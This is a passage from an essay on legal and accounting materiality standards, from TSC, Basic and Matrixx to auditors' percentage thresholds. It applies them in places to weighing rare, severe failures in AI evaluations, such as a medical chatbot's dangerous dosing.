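For the same reason, a shareholder need not prove that anyone would have voted differently, only that the fact would probably have had "actual significance" in a reasonable shareholder's deliberations. Someone who learned that the premium might be only 2%, thought hard about it and still voted yes would have found the fact important. In a 1970 case, the Court had already held that a shareholder who shows a material defect in a proxy statement need not also prove that it changed the outcome of the vote, as long as the request for votes was an essential step in completing the deal. Because shareholders need not prove a changed vote, courts have to rely on materiality to screen out trivial complaints.

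The Court did not settle Northway's claim. It held only that reasonable people could disagree about whether the omissions were important, and it left the decision on the warrants to a trial. Marshall thought the jury or trial judge who hears the evidence should decide what a reasonable shareholder would infer from a set of facts.

### From voting to buying and selling

In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court extended the test to people who buy and sell shares. Combustion Engineering began merger talks with Basic in 1976. Basic publicly denied the talks three times in 1977 and 1978, and in December 1978 its board accepted an offer of $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold after the first denial sued, saying that the denials had kept the price down. The Court adopted the *TSC* standard for Rule 10b-5, an SEC rule against fraud in securities trading, so the relevant decision became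 whether to trade.

The justices also rejected Basic's argument that merger talks are immaterial until the companies agree on a price and a structure. One defence of that rule was that news of tentative talks would mislead investors. The Court quoted another judge's reply that this treats investors as "nitwits" who cannot understand that mergers often fail. It accepted that a fixed rule would be easier to follow, but a rule that makes one fact decisive in every case will treat too much or too little as material. For uncertain events, the Court preferred to weigh the probability of the event against its magnitude.

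The appeals court had taken the other shortcut, holding that even unimportant talks become material once a company denies them, because the denial is then untrue. The Supreme Court disagreed, because a false statement about an insignificant fact does not make that fact significant.

Jurors now hear the test in much the same words. The Ninth Circuit's *18.3 Securities—Misrepresentations or Omissions—Materiality*, a model instruction for juries in western US states, requires them to decide whether the person suing has shown that the misrepresentation or omission was more likely than not material. They must judge by the circumstances at the time of the statement, so a company is not liable merely because a fact that looked minor later proved important.

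### "Could", "would" and "probable" in accounting

Accountants have had the same argument about "could" that the Supreme Court had about "might". Until 2018 the IASB, whose accounting rules many countries use, treated information as material if omitting or misstating it "could influence" users' decisions. Some critics thought this required too much disclosure, because almost anything could influence somebody.

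The IASB's *Definition of Material (Amendments to IAS 1 and IAS 8)* (2018) changed the phrase to "could reasonably be expected to influence". It also limited the relevant readers to "primary users", meaning existing and potential investors, lenders and other creditors. Some commenters wanted the board to write "would" instead of "could". The board refused because companies might then presume information was immaterial until someone proved that it would change a decision.

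The IASB also added "obscuring" to its definition, so a company can now fail its readers by burying an important fact among unimportant ones. Marshall, by contrast, had used the danger of overwhelming readers with unimportant facts as a reason to require less disclosure.

The US bodies moved towards the Supreme Court's wording at about the same time. The FASB's *Conceptual Framework for Financial Reporting* (2018) replaced a definition that had once been identical to the IASB's. Under the new definition, an error is material if it is "probable" that correcting it would have changed or influenced the judgement of a reasonable person relying on the report. NYSSCPA's *FASB Releases Raft of New Updates Aimed at Improving Disclosures* notes that this restored wording the FASB had dropped in 2010. In 2015 the board had proposed going further by calling materiality a legal concept, but companies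 and accountants objected that this might imply that only lawyers could judge it.

The AICPA followed in 2019. Its auditing rules had used the phrase "could reasonably be expected to influence", according to Free Writings' *AICPA Issues Statements on Standards Amending Concept of Materiality* (2020), and they now refer to a substantial likelihood that an error "would influence" a reasonable user's judgement. The PCAOB takes its wording directly from *TSC*. The four definitions now compare as follows:

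| Body | How likely the effect must be | Effect on the reader |
|---|---|---|
| IASB | Could reasonably be expected | Influences the decisions of primary users |
| FASB | Probable | Changes or influences a reasonable person's judgement |
| AICPA | Substantial likelihood | Influences a reasonable user's judgement |
| PCAOB | Substantial likelihood | Significantly alters the total mix for a reasonable investor |

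The gap between the definitions is probably small in practice, although the IASB's threshold is the lowest on paper and the FASB considered its own definition and the IASB's too different to reconcile. The Journal of Accountancy's *ASB aligns with other US standard setters on materiality* (2019) reports that the AICPA neither expected nor intended any change in how US firms audit. In 2018 the FASB described its restored definition as the same in substance as the AICPA's, even though the AICPA was still using the international wording. None of this measures what auditors do, but if the choice of verb made a large difference, the people who write the rules would probably have noticed.

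Companies' incentives may matter more than the wording of the definition of materiality. When the IASB collected complaints about materiality, it found that most of the difficulty lay in how companies behaved. Some used the disclosure rules as a checklist because this took less effort than judgement and made a challenge from an auditor or regulator less likely, and a better definition doesn't remove either incentive.

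All four definitions depend on an effect on the reader's decision or judgement. The IPSASB (2025), which writes international accounting rules for governments and other public bodies, uses the IASB's phrase but also counts information as material if it could affect how a public body accounts for its conduct. A city's residents may be entitled to know where their taxes went even if they have no decision to make.

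### False statements to the government

Judges apply a weaker test to people who lie to the government. In *Kungys v. United States* (1988), the government wanted to revoke the citizenship of an immigrant who had lied about his date and place of birth. The US Supreme Court held that a false statement to officials is material if it has "a natural tendency to influence" their decision.

In his opinion, Justice Antonin Scalia considered the chance that the truth would have led officials to investigate, and the chance that the investigation would then have uncovered a reason to refuse citizenship. He thought it would make little difference whether these chances were 100% and 20%, 51% and 51%, or even 30% and 30%, which multiply to overall chances of 20%, 26% and 9%. A lie can therefore be material even if the officials would very probably have made the same decision without it.

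The test still excludes some lies. In a part of the opinion that lacked a majority, Scalia concluded that the false birth details in the citizenship application were not material, because nobody had shown that the true ones would predictably have led officials to anything relevant. In *Maslenjak v. United States* (2017), a criminal case about obtaining citizenship illegally, the Court required a closer connection between the offence and the grant of citizenship, as The Insightful Immigration Blog explains.

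The *Kungys* wording also applies in prosecutions for false statements. According to the US Department of Justice's *911. Materiality*, an archived guide for prosecutors, the statement must have been capable of influencing the decision but need not have influenced it. In *United States v. Gaudin* (1995), which concerned false statements about federally insured home loans, the Supreme Court held that a jury must decide whether a statement was material and must be sure beyond a reasonable doubt.

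The *Gaudin* opinion breaks the problem into three questions, which the Fifth Circuit (1996) later repeated: what the person said, what decision the agency was trying to make, and whether the statement was material to that decision. Most of the severity scales for AI skip the second question.

### Evidence that prosecutors withhold

A stronger test applies to prosecutors who withhold evidence. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the Supreme Court held that a prosecutor who withholds material evidence favourable to the accused, even in good faith, violates the right to a fair trial. *United States v. Bagley* (1985) defined evidence as material if there is a "reasonable probability" that the trial would have ended differently had the defence received it. A probability is reasonable if it is high enough to undermine confidence in the verdict. *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995) made clear that a reasonable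 probability can be less than 50%, and that judges must consider all the withheld evidence together.

Under *Brady*, the result has to be in doubt, whereas in *TSC* it was enough that the fact would have mattered to a reasonable shareholder's thinking. If a jury would have taken a withheld witness statement seriously but would almost certainly have convicted anyway, the statement isn't material. The test is also awkward to use in advance, because a prosecutor has to decide what to hand over before the trial, when there is no verdict to assess.

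### Patent applications

The strongest test comes from a patent case, *Therasense, Inc. v. Becton, Dickinson and Company*, which the Federal Circuit decided in 2011. Abbott, a healthcare company, held a patent on a blood glucose test strip that worked without a protective membrane. One of its earlier patents had described such a membrane as used "optionally, but preferably" on live blood. Abbott told the US patent office that specialists would not have understood this to mean that the membrane was optional for whole blood. But it had told the European patent office that the membrane was optional, and it never showed the US examiner its European filings.

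A document withheld from the patent office used to be material if there was a substantial likelihood that a reasonable examiner would consider it important in deciding on the application. This is the *TSC* test with an examiner in place of the shareholder. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, later adopted a stricter "but-for" test, under which a withheld document is generally material only if the patent office would have refused a claim had it known of the document. Serious deliberate deception, such as a plainly false sworn statement, is material even if it fails this test. The judges reasoned that people seldom go to such lengths unless they expect the lie to work.

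The court made the change mainly because patent examiners were receiving the kind of avalanche of information Marshall had feared. Accusations of concealment had become routine in patent cases, and a successful one made the whole patent unenforceable, so applicants protected themselves by sending examiners everything they could find. In one case the US government described to the court, an applicant sent 900 references without indicating which ones mattered.

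This seems to count against the *TSC* wording, since very similar wording had failed to prevent over-disclosure. But the patent office had replaced that wording with a different definition in 1992, the courts had at times accepted carelessness as proof of intent to deceive, and the penalty was unusually harsh. Any of these could have frightened applicants into disclosing too much.

Six of the eleven judges adopted the but-for test, while four preferred the patent office's broader rule, as Noonan (2011) notes.

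A but-for test is easier to apply to a patent than to a shareholder vote. An examiner applies published rules to a written file, so a judge can add the missing document and go through the decision again. A court can only guess how thousands of shareholders, each voting for their own reasons, would have voted without the error. The FASB similarly says of financial information that readers draw on many sources, so it is hard to tell how much one item affected a decision, even afterwards.

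Materiality is only one of the things an accuser has to prove, so the weakest materiality test doesn't necessarily produce the most convictions or lawsuits. To convict someone of lying to the government, prosecutors must also prove that the lie was deliberate, and they must prove every element beyond a reasonable doubt. Under *Brady*, the prosecutor's intentions don't matter, but the withheld evidence needs a stronger link to the verdict. The Federal Circuit requires both a strong link and an intent to deceive, because the penalty is severe. Some of these tests therefore depend on proof of intent, which would be missing if someone applied them to honest mistakes.

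### One mistake under five tests

Suppose a surveyor's report gives the age of a warehouse roof as 6 years when it is really 16, and the roof will soon need replacing at a cost of $400,000. A company's directors read the report before deciding whether to buy the warehouse. The importance of the mistake depends on the price, so the table gives invented figures for four prices:

| Price of the warehouse | Cost of the roof as a share of the price | Careful readers who would consider the mistake important | Chance of a different decision |
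|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.4% | 3 in 100 | Under 1% |
| $10 million | 4% | 60 in 100 | 5% |
| $2 million | 20% | 95 in 100 | 30% |
| $1 million | 40% | 99 in 100 | 80% |

In reality each legal test belongs to its own field, and the Supreme Court has not put a percentage on "substantial likelihood" or "reasonable probability". If the tests did apply to the report, the verdicts would probably be:

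| Test | $100 million | $10 million | $2 million | $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reasonable reader might consider it important (rejected in *TSC*) | Material | Material | Material | Material |
| Natural tendency to influence (*Kungys*) | Arguable | Material | Material | Material |
| Substantial likelihood that a reasonable reader would consider it important (*TSC*) | Immaterial | Material | Material | Material |
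| Reasonable probability of a different decision (*Brady* and *Bagley*) | Immaterial | Probably immaterial | Probably material | Material |
| Different decision but for the mistake (*Therasense*) | Immaterial | Immaterial | Immaterial | Material |

The accounting and auditing definitions would lead to the same verdicts as *TSC* at all four prices. The IASB's phrase "could reasonably be expected" might cover a few more mistakes than the other definitions, perhaps those that 20 or 30 readers in 100 would care about, but it is unlikely to cover those that only three would.

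At $10 million, the *TSC* and but-for tests disagree, although the mistake is the same. Most careful directors would want to know about the roof, perhaps to negotiate a lower price or set money aside, but very few would abandon the purchase. An evaluator who counted only errors that reversed a decision would leave this one out.

Whether an error is material can also depend on the rest of the report. Suppose the page with the wrong age also has a clear photograph of the roofer's invoice, with the correct date. Under the *TSC* test the mistake may no longer be material, because a careful reader would notice the contradiction. Under the *Kungys* test it probably still would be, because the wrong age could influence a reader even if these particular readers caught it.

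### The reasonable investor

These standards depend on a hypothetical reader. Ninth Circuit courts presume that a reasonable investor acts with care, looks for relevant information, and pays attention to hedges and disclaimers. The Journal of Accountancy explains that auditors following AICPA standards may assume that reasonable users know something about business and accounting, study the statements diligently, and understand that auditors work to a level of materiality. The FASB concedes that even well-informed and diligent readers sometimes need an adviser.

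The main objection is that many real investors buy shares on a tip or a headline and never open the accounts, so a court that applies a test based on the careful reader can treat a statement as harmless when it misled thousands of people. In 2024, for example, the Ninth Circuit treated a drug company's statements about a promising cure for COVID-19 as mere corporate optimism. A careful investor would perhaps have discounted them, but a frightened or excited one might have bought the shares.

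Judges do not always check the hypothetical reasonable investor against what real investors did. The Ninth Circuit has held that movements in a company's share price are relevant to whether investors relied on a statement, but not to whether the statement was material. Under *Basic*, courts presume that people who trade at the market price rely on public statements, because the price reflects those statements. A company can rebut this presumption by showing that its statement did not affect the price.

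The usual reply is that an objective standard makes the duty to disclose predictable. If materiality depended on what each reader cared about, a company could never be sure it had disclosed enough, because it can't interview all its shareholders before it publishes its accounts, and many of the people who will rely on them don't own shares yet. With a hypothetical careful reader, the company can decide in advance what to disclose, and it can't excuse a serious omission by pointing out that its shareholders are careless. On this view, the reasonable investor standard defines what companies owe their readers, so evidence that real people read less carefully doesn't refute it.

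This seems right as a defence of having some objective standard, but it doesn't show that the standard should assume so much care and knowledge, since a less sophisticated hypothetical reader could be just as predictable. The predictability also has limits, because *TSC* and *Basic* both leave materiality to a judgement about all the circumstances. In *TSC*, the Seventh Circuit thought several omissions were so clearly material that no trial was necessary, while eight Supreme Court justices thought reasonable people could disagree about every one of them.

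## Probability, magnitude and statistical significance

Many of the facts investors care about concern events that may never happen, such as a merger, a lawsuit or the opening of a mine. For these, US courts weigh both how likely the event is and how much it would matter. The same reasoning applies to AI failures that are rare but severe, which an ordinary test can easily miss.

### The first drill hole at Timmins

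The rule comes from a case about insiders who bought shares in their own company. In November 1963, Texas Gulf Sulphur drilled an exploratory hole near Timmins, Ontario, where an aerial survey had found unusual rock. The company's chief geologist estimated by eye that the core, the cylinder of rock from the drill, averaged 1.15% copper and 8.64% zinc over 599 feet. Four of its expert witnesses had never seen or heard of a comparable first hole.

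The company wanted to buy the surrounding land cheaply, so it hid the hole and deliberately drilled a worthless one elsewhere. Meanwhile several insiders, and people they were said to have tipped off, bought shares and calls (options to buy shares at a fixed price). Before the drilling they owned 1,135 shares and no calls, and they ended up with 8,235 shares and 12,300 calls. In April 1964 the company announced that it had found at least 25 million tons of ore. The share price rose from about $17 when drilling began to about $58 by mid-May.

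The trial judge thought the first core was too "remote" from a working mine to be material, since the defence's experts agreed that one core can't establish that a mine exists. The appeals court disagreed. In *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur Co*, Judge Waterman (1968) wrote that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on balancing "the indicated probability that the event will occur" against its expected magnitude, in light of the company's activity as a whole. The chance of a mine was more than marginal, and the mine would be vast and close enough to the surface to dig cheaply.

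The insiders' own purchases counted heavily against them. Some had never bought calls before, and four of them together spent more than $100,000 on shares and calls. Waterman called this trading the only truly objective evidence that the core was material. Similarly, if an AI developer calls a failure trivial but takes engineers off other work to fix it, the reassignment is probably better evidence of the failure's importance than the statement.

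### Merger talks at Basic

The Supreme Court adopted the same balance in *Basic*, the case about a company that denied its merger talks three times. In October 1977, after heavy trading had taken the shares to a new high, Basic's president told a newspaper that no negotiations were under way. Twice in the autumn of 1978, the company said it knew of no developments that would explain the trading. The trial judge ruled for Basic because the talks were not "destined, with reasonable certainty" to produce an agreement in principle on price and structure.

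Supporters of the agreement-in-principle rule argued that it protected secrecy, since early publicity can start a bidding war and drive away a buyer. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that the need for secrecy affects when a company should disclose its talks, not whether investors would find them important. A company can usually keep its talks quiet by saying "no comment", but the rejected rule would also have let it lie about them until the two sides had agreed on a price.

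The justices also endorsed an argument by Judge Friendly of the Second Circuit. He reasoned that being bought by a larger company in a merger is the most important event that can happen to a small company, its "death", so merger talks can become material early even though most early talks probably fail. To judge probability, a court can look for board resolutions, instructions to investment bankers and direct negotiations. To judge magnitude, it can look at the size of the two companies and the likely premium over the market price. The justices sent the case back to the lower courts without deciding whether Basic's talks were material.

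### Multiplying probability by magnitude

Neither court said how to strike the balance, but lawyers often treat it as multiplication. Terrell (2021), in *Materiality In Review*, describes materiality under *Basic* as effectively the product of the two factors. Suppose a company has a 1% chance of losing $100 million in one lawsuit and a 40% chance of losing $1 million in another:

0.01 × $100 million = $1 million

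0.40 × $1 million = $400,000

The less likely loss has an expected cost 2.5 times that of the more likely one. Whether either is material depends on the company. A company that earns $5 billion a year could ignore both. One with $60 million in assets could pay the smaller claim, but the larger would bankrupt it. Expected cost is also the same for a 1% chance of losing $100 million as for a certain loss of $1 million. An investor with shares in hundreds of companies might consider the two equivalent, but someone with all their savings in this company probably wouldn't.

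Courts have not set a cut-off for the product of probability and magnitude. In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson*, a 2008 encyclopedia entry from NYU Law, the legal scholar Stephen Choi asks whether the cut-off is $1 million, $10 million or some other amount. Choi also points out that jurors have to estimate how likely an event looked years earlier, and may overestimate the likelihood because they know the event happened. In the *Basic* decision, the justices quoted an advisory committee's warning that nobody can translate materiality into a numerical formula.

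Companies complain that the materiality standard is too uncertain. Directors and officers may not trade in their company's shares while they hold material information that the public lacks. Heminway (2003), in *Materiality Guidance in the Context of Insider Trading*, argues that the imprecise standard makes it hard for them to know when this ban applies. She wants more presumptions, fixed rules and "safe harbours", which guarantee protection to anyone who meets set conditions. The complaint is fair, but the Supreme Court rejected a fixed rule in *Basic*.

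The SEC uses a different approach for the section of a company's reports where managers discuss results and prospects. Managers first ask whether an event is reasonably likely, and they can leave out remote events however large. As Terrell recounts, in 2020 the SEC refused to replace this rule with the *Basic* balance, partly because the balance could lead companies to report large but improbable events. It also thought the balance worked better for mergers, whose probability and effects people can readily estimate, than for events they know little about.

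The two approaches can rank the same risks in opposite orders. The $100 million lawsuit has the higher expected cost, but managers could probably leave it out as remote, while the $1 million lawsuit would meet the likelihood threshold and might need disclosure if the company was small enough. For AI systems, a minimum probability would exclude the failures that most need attention unless evaluators are careful about what the probability refers to. A failure that seems remote in a single use, at one in 2,000, has a 99.3% chance of occurring at least once in 10,000 uses.

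### Zicam and the lost sense of smell

In *Basic* the probability concerned a future event, but sometimes the uncertainty is about whether a product is already causing harm. The Supreme Court's *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011) concerned Zicam Cold Remedy, a zinc product that people sprayed or squeezed into their noses. Zicam made up about 70% of Matrixx's sales. Investors sued because the company had not disclosed reports that users were losing their sense of smell. The justices had to assume the investors' account was true, since there had been no trial.

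According to that account, a doctor called Matrixx's customer service line in 1999 about a group of patients who had lost their sense of smell, and mentioned earlier studies suggesting that zinc in the nose could be harmful. In 2002 a Matrixx vice president called a researcher at the University of Colorado about a similar complaint and told her other customers had complained too. She sent him summaries of earlier research on zinc. By September 2003 one of her colleagues had seen ten such patients, and she and the colleague planned to present the cases in a poster at a medical conference. Matrixx warned the colleague that he did not have permission to name the company or its products, and he removed Zicam's name from the poster.

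In October 2003 Matrixx told investors that Zicam was "poised for growth" and that revenue would rise by more than 50%. In a November filing with the SEC, it warned that lawsuits over its products could hurt the business, but did not mention that two users had already sued, alleging that they had lost their sense of smell. In January 2004 it raised its forecast for revenue growth to 80%.

The news came out in early 2004:

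| Date | Event | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| January 30 | Dow Jones reports that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is looking into complaints | Falls from $13.55 to $11.97 |
| February 2 | Matrixx calls the claims "completely unfounded and misleading" | Recovers to $13.40 the next day |
| February 6 | A national television programme reports the Colorado findings | Falls to $9.94 |

Later that month Matrixx disclosed that a panel of doctors and scientists it had convened found too little evidence to say whether the product affected smell. Matrixx had earlier made the much stronger statement that the claims were unfounded.

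### Why the Court refused a statistical rule

Matrixx argued that reports of harm cannot be material unless there are enough of them to show a statistically significant risk that the product is the cause. It said that anything less was anecdote, which a reasonable investor would ignore. This standard would have given companies the clear rule they wanted.

The justices unanimously rejected this argument. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that it wrongly assumed statistical significance to be the only reliable sign of a cause. If a side effect is rare, researchers may never collect enough data for a significant result, and an experiment that might injure people can be unethical. Doctors and regulators therefore use other evidence, such as whether the injury came soon after the patient took the drug, whether larger doses did more damage, and whether there is a plausible biological explanation. The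 FDA sometimes acts on suspicion alone. Its 2009 warning letter to Matrixx cited 130 reports of lost smell, the small number of such reports about other nasal cold remedies, and published research on zinc, but no statistically significant data. If regulators act on such evidence, investors have reason to care about it. Bloomberg Law's *Trapped in the Matrixx* explains that the reports might lead to FDA action or costly lawsuits.

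The blog post *The Mattrix* (2011) complains in its title that the Court missed the difference between statistical significance and study design. The distinction matters here because people who buy cold remedies mostly have colds, which can damage the sense of smell. Even thousands of reports from Zicam users would not separate the effect of the product from the effect of the cold. The FDA's comparison with other nasal remedies helps more because their users have colds too. One of the reported patients had lost his sense of smell without having a cold, which also suggested that Zicam was the cause.

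Still, the Supreme Court held that the mere existence of reports is not enough to make them material. Matrixx's lawyer said that drug companies receive anecdotal reports almost every day, according to the hearing transcript (Supreme Court, 2011), and the opinion noted that the FDA had recorded nearly 500,000 in 2009. The "something more" that the Court required can come from the reports' source, content and context. In this case, three medical professionals had described more than ten patients, and earlier studies suggested how zinc could damage the sense of smell. Matrixx depended on the product for most of its sales, and few consumers would risk that damage when they could buy other cold remedies.

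The ruling required companies to disclose material information only when leaving it out would make their other statements misleading. It allowed the lawsuit to continue, but it did not establish that Zicam had harmed anyone or that Matrixx had committed fraud. The New York Times reported that Matrixx recalled the nasal products in 2009, after the FDA warned consumers not to use them.

### Rare failures in AI tests

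Matrixx had defended Zicam by pointing out that nobody in its clinical trials had reported a loss of smell. For a rare side effect, that is weak evidence unless the trials are very large, and the same is true of a clean result in an AI test. Suppose a medical chatbot gives a dangerous dose once in 2,000 uses. If an evaluator runs 1,000 independent tests that resemble real use, the chance of seeing no failures is

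(1 − 1/2,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

The test misses the failure about 61% of the time, although a million real uses would produce about 500 dangerous doses. The evaluator would need about 6,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

The tests in a benchmark are often not independent. NOHARM has 1,100 tasks, but they come from 100 patient cases. If a failure depends on the patient's underlying problem, the benchmark has only about 100 chances to reveal it. It would miss a failure that affects one in 2,000 such problems about 95% of the time.

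Requiring statistical significance would make the failure even harder to detect. Suppose the evaluator compares the chatbot with an older one that never gives a dangerous dose, and runs 1,000 tests on each. The older chatbot would have no failures, so the newer one would have to fail at least six times for Fisher's exact test to give a p-value below 0.05. The chance of that is about 1 in 70,000, so the evaluator would almost certainly report no significant difference between the chatbots, even though only the newer one can give a dangerous dose.

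Considering an error's probability and magnitude together can reveal risks that a test overlooks. Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose once in 2,000 uses, and each one does $500,000 of harm, an average of $250 per use. It also gives a wrong pharmacy address once in 20 uses, which costs someone $100 in wasted time and travel, an average of $5 per use. In 1,000 tests, an evaluator would see about 50 wrong addresses and probably no dangerous doses, though the doses do 50 times as much harm on average.

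### When an anecdote should count

Anecdotes are also not always decisive. Suppose two million people ask a chatbot about a headache in a year, and one in 10,000 of them would have a stroke within a week of asking, whatever it said. About 200 people would have a stroke soon after using the chatbot, even if all its advice was excellent. Some of their families would blame the chatbot, and a few of their stories might spread widely.

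A developer who reacted to each story by making the chatbot refuse more questions could do more harm than good, because a chatbot that refuses to discuss headaches will also fail to tell some people that they need to go to hospital.

The source, content and context of a report also matter when the error is an AI's. A doctor's report that includes the full conversation and identifies the wrong dose is much more useful to the developer than an anonymous post saying that the chatbot is dangerous. AI developers can also test for a failure more easily than Matrixx could. Nobody could ethically have given zinc to thousands of people to see how many lost their sense of smell, but a developer can ask a chatbot the same question thousands of times without hurting anyone. One credible report can therefore justify more tests, even if it proves very little about how often the failure occurs.

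How much evidence a developer needs should also depend on the downsides of acting on it. US rules require a drug's maker to add a warning to the label as soon as there is reasonable evidence linking the drug to a serious hazard, even if no one has proved that the drug causes it. A warning does little harm if the suspicion turns out to be wrong. Withdrawing a useful medical chatbot could leave many people without advice, so a developer should usually want stronger evidence first, unless the chatbot's errors could do such severe harm that waiting would be worse.

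## Numerical thresholds in accounting and auditing

US courts have refused to set a numerical threshold for materiality, but auditors can't plan their work without one. They have to decide at the start which accounts to test and how many invoices to check, and both depend on how large an error they need to find. The PCAOB therefore requires auditors to set overall materiality as a specific amount of money, but doesn't give a formula for it. Auditors presume that misstatements above this amount matter to readers of the financial statements as a whole.

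### How an auditor sets the amount

Most auditors set the materiality threshold as a percentage of a base amount, such as pre-tax profit. ICAEW's *Materiality in the audit of financial statements* (2017), a guide from the professional body for accountants in England and Wales, adds the step of justifying the choice of base and percentage. The base should be the figure that readers of the financial statements care about most. For most profit-making companies that is pre-tax profit, but it might be total spending for a charity or assets for a company that owns investment property.

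The percentage depends on the base, since revenue and assets are usually much larger than profit. The customary ranges come from audit firms' internal manuals. Paik, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Materiality Thresholds*, quote these from the eight largest US firms:

| Base amount | Range |
|---|---|
| Pre-tax income | 3% to 10% |
| Revenue | 0.5% to 5% |
| Total assets | 0.25% to 2% |

The auditing standards prescribe none of these percentages. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 320* (2025), the UK regulator's version of the international standard, gives two examples, 5% of pre-tax profit for a manufacturer and 1% of revenue or spending for a non-profit body, but says that higher or lower percentages may be appropriate.

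Auditors then adjust for circumstances. If the owner of a small company takes most of its profit as salary, the auditor may add the salary back before applying the percentage. The auditor must also set a lower amount for any account in which a smaller error would influence readers, such as directors' pay or a company's dealings with its own managers. In ICAEW's worked example, overall materiality is £140,000, but the amount for transactions with related individuals is £5,000. If the auditor based the amounts on a profit forecast and the real profit turns out much lower, the auditor may have to reduce them during the audit.

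### One company, several thresholds

Suppose a company has revenue of $60 million, purchases of $50 million and pre-tax income of $4 million. Its auditor finds that it failed to record another $250,000 of purchases, for goods it has already sold. The company recorded 99.5% of its purchases by value, which sounds very accurate. But the error equals 6.25% of its income, because income is a small difference between two large numbers. Whether the error exceeds overall materiality depends on how the auditor calculated it:

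| Method | Overall materiality | The $250,000 error |
|---|---|---|
| 3% of income | $120,000 | Above |
| 5% of income | $200,000 | Above |
| 10% of income | $400,000 | Below |
| 0.5% of revenue | $300,000 | Below |
| 1% of revenue | $600,000 | Below |

All five methods are within the customary ranges, so an auditor who chose a method after finding the error could judge the error either material or immaterial.

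Some auditors used to average the results from several bases. ICAEW objects that the average will probably be too large for at least one of them. In this example, the average of 5% of income and 1% of revenue is $400,000, or 10% of income, which is a large share if investors mostly care about income.

The same problem affects any percentage limit on AI errors. Suppose a medical chatbot gives 10,000 answers, 500 of them about doses, and 40 of those 500 are dangerous. Those 40 are 0.4% of all answers but 8% of the answers about doses. A hospital that accepts up to 1% would pass the chatbot if it counted all answers, but fail it if it counted only the answers about doses.

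### When profit is near zero

Suppose that the next year the company's revenue is still $60 million, but its pre-tax income falls to $100,000. A threshold of 5% of income would then be only $5,000, and the auditor would have to look for errors as small as 1/12,000 of revenue. If the company broke even, the threshold would be zero.

There is some logic to this, because an error that turns a loss into a profit does seem important. ICAEW accepts that, but points out that it would sooner or later leave the auditor of a multi-billion-pound business with a tiny threshold. Auditors have several ways to avoid this:

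- **Average several years.** If the company earned $4.3 million and $4 million in the two previous years, its three-year average is $2.8 million, and 5% of that is $140,000.
- **Add back unusual costs.** If a fire caused $3.9 million of losses, the auditor could use the $4 million that the company would otherwise have earned, for a threshold of $200,000.
- **Change the base.** Between 0.5% and 1% of revenue is still $300,000 to $600,000.

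The possible thresholds for the same year now range from $5,000 to $600,000. ICAEW warns that it would be dubious to average across a lasting change in the business just to get the figure the auditor wanted.

Switching to revenue as the benchmark can also produce strange results. In ICAEW's worked example, a company has revenue of £13.6 million and a pre-tax profit of £161,000. The auditor takes 1% of revenue and rounds it up to £140,000. That is 87% of the year's profit, so an error could account for most of the profit and still be below overall materiality. A threshold of 5% of profit would have been about £8,000.

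Auditors often use adjusted profit. The FRC's *Snapshot 2* (2023) covers 396 UK audit reports from 2021, and auditors used adjusted profit in 46% of those on FTSE 100 companies, the largest on the London Stock Exchange. The adjustments are sometimes hard to justify. The FRC's *Audit Quality Thematic Review* (2017) objected to auditors adding back asset write-downs when a company has similar ones year after year, since they are a normal part of its business.

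### The 5% rule of thumb

The 5% rule grew out of common practice. When the FASB considered materiality for its older conceptual framework, one study had suggested that a threshold of 5% to 10% of net income was widely used, while another had found that auditors judged materiality differently from one another. The board refused to set a general formula because it thought no formula could replace experienced judgement.

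In the 1990s some companies abused the rule. FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure* quotes Arthur Levitt, then the SEC's chairman, complaining that companies deliberately recorded errors within a percentage ceiling and then excused them as immaterial. Levitt said that materiality "is not a bright line cutoff of three or five percent" and asked the SEC's staff for guidance.

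The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) describes a company that has overstated its net income by 4%. The managers and the auditor conclude that this is immaterial because no item is wrong by more than 5%. The bulletin says they may not assume this, since relying only on a percentage "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law". An auditor can start by presuming that an error below 5% is unlikely to be material, but must then consider the circumstances, such as whether the error hides a breach of law. The bulletin gives the SEC staff's interpretation and is not a formal SEC rule.

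In 2005 the Journal of Accountancy still called the 5% rule of thumb the fundamental basis for working estimates of materiality, on the assumption that a change of 5% or less in net income would not influence a reasonable investor. *The Materiality of Accounting Errors* (Acito, Burks and Johnson, 2019) cites a review of the eight largest audit firms' manuals, which found that six of the firms expected, suggested or required a threshold of 5% of pre-tax income. The number may appeal partly because it is familiar. Some chairs of audit committees, the groups of directors who oversee a company's audit, told the FRC that they took comfort from a "standard" 5%.

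### What auditors and companies do

US auditors usually keep their thresholds private, but the PCAOB collects them when it inspects audits. Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper (2019), in *Auditors' Quantitative Materiality Judgments*, analysed the thresholds that the eight largest firms reported for 4,284 annual audits of 2,150 companies. The most common was 5% of pre-tax income, but thresholds varied a lot. Differences in income, revenue and assets explained about 90% of the variation in the dollar amounts. Even with a figure that high, auditors could disagree considerably about a particular company, because almost any method gives large companies large thresholds.

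Choudhary and colleagues also worked out where each threshold fell within the normal range for similar companies. Auditors with thresholds near the top of the range spent fewer hours on the audit, charged less and proposed smaller corrections. In extreme cases, their clients were more likely to later restate their accounts (formally correct published figures). A higher threshold lets an auditor do less testing, so it is plausible that more errors get through. But auditors who are lax about thresholds may be lax in other ways too, so the high thresholds may not have caused the restatements.

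Acito and colleagues studied how companies defend their judgements that errors are immaterial. When a company discloses that it has corrected such an error, the SEC's staff sometimes ask it to explain its judgement. The researchers read 108 of these exchanges, about errors that companies disclosed from 2009 to 2015. In 76 of them, the company gave the error as a percentage of earnings. Although every company had called its error immaterial, the largest percentage it gave was at least 7.9% in three-quarters of those cases and at least 23.7% in half.

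The sample contains only errors that companies had called immaterial, and SEC staff had asked about only 4.2% of those, usually larger ones, so it can't show what share of all errors above 5% companies call immaterial. It shows that 5% isn't a firm limit, especially since the staff explicitly disputed a company's argument about size in only 6.4% of the exchanges.

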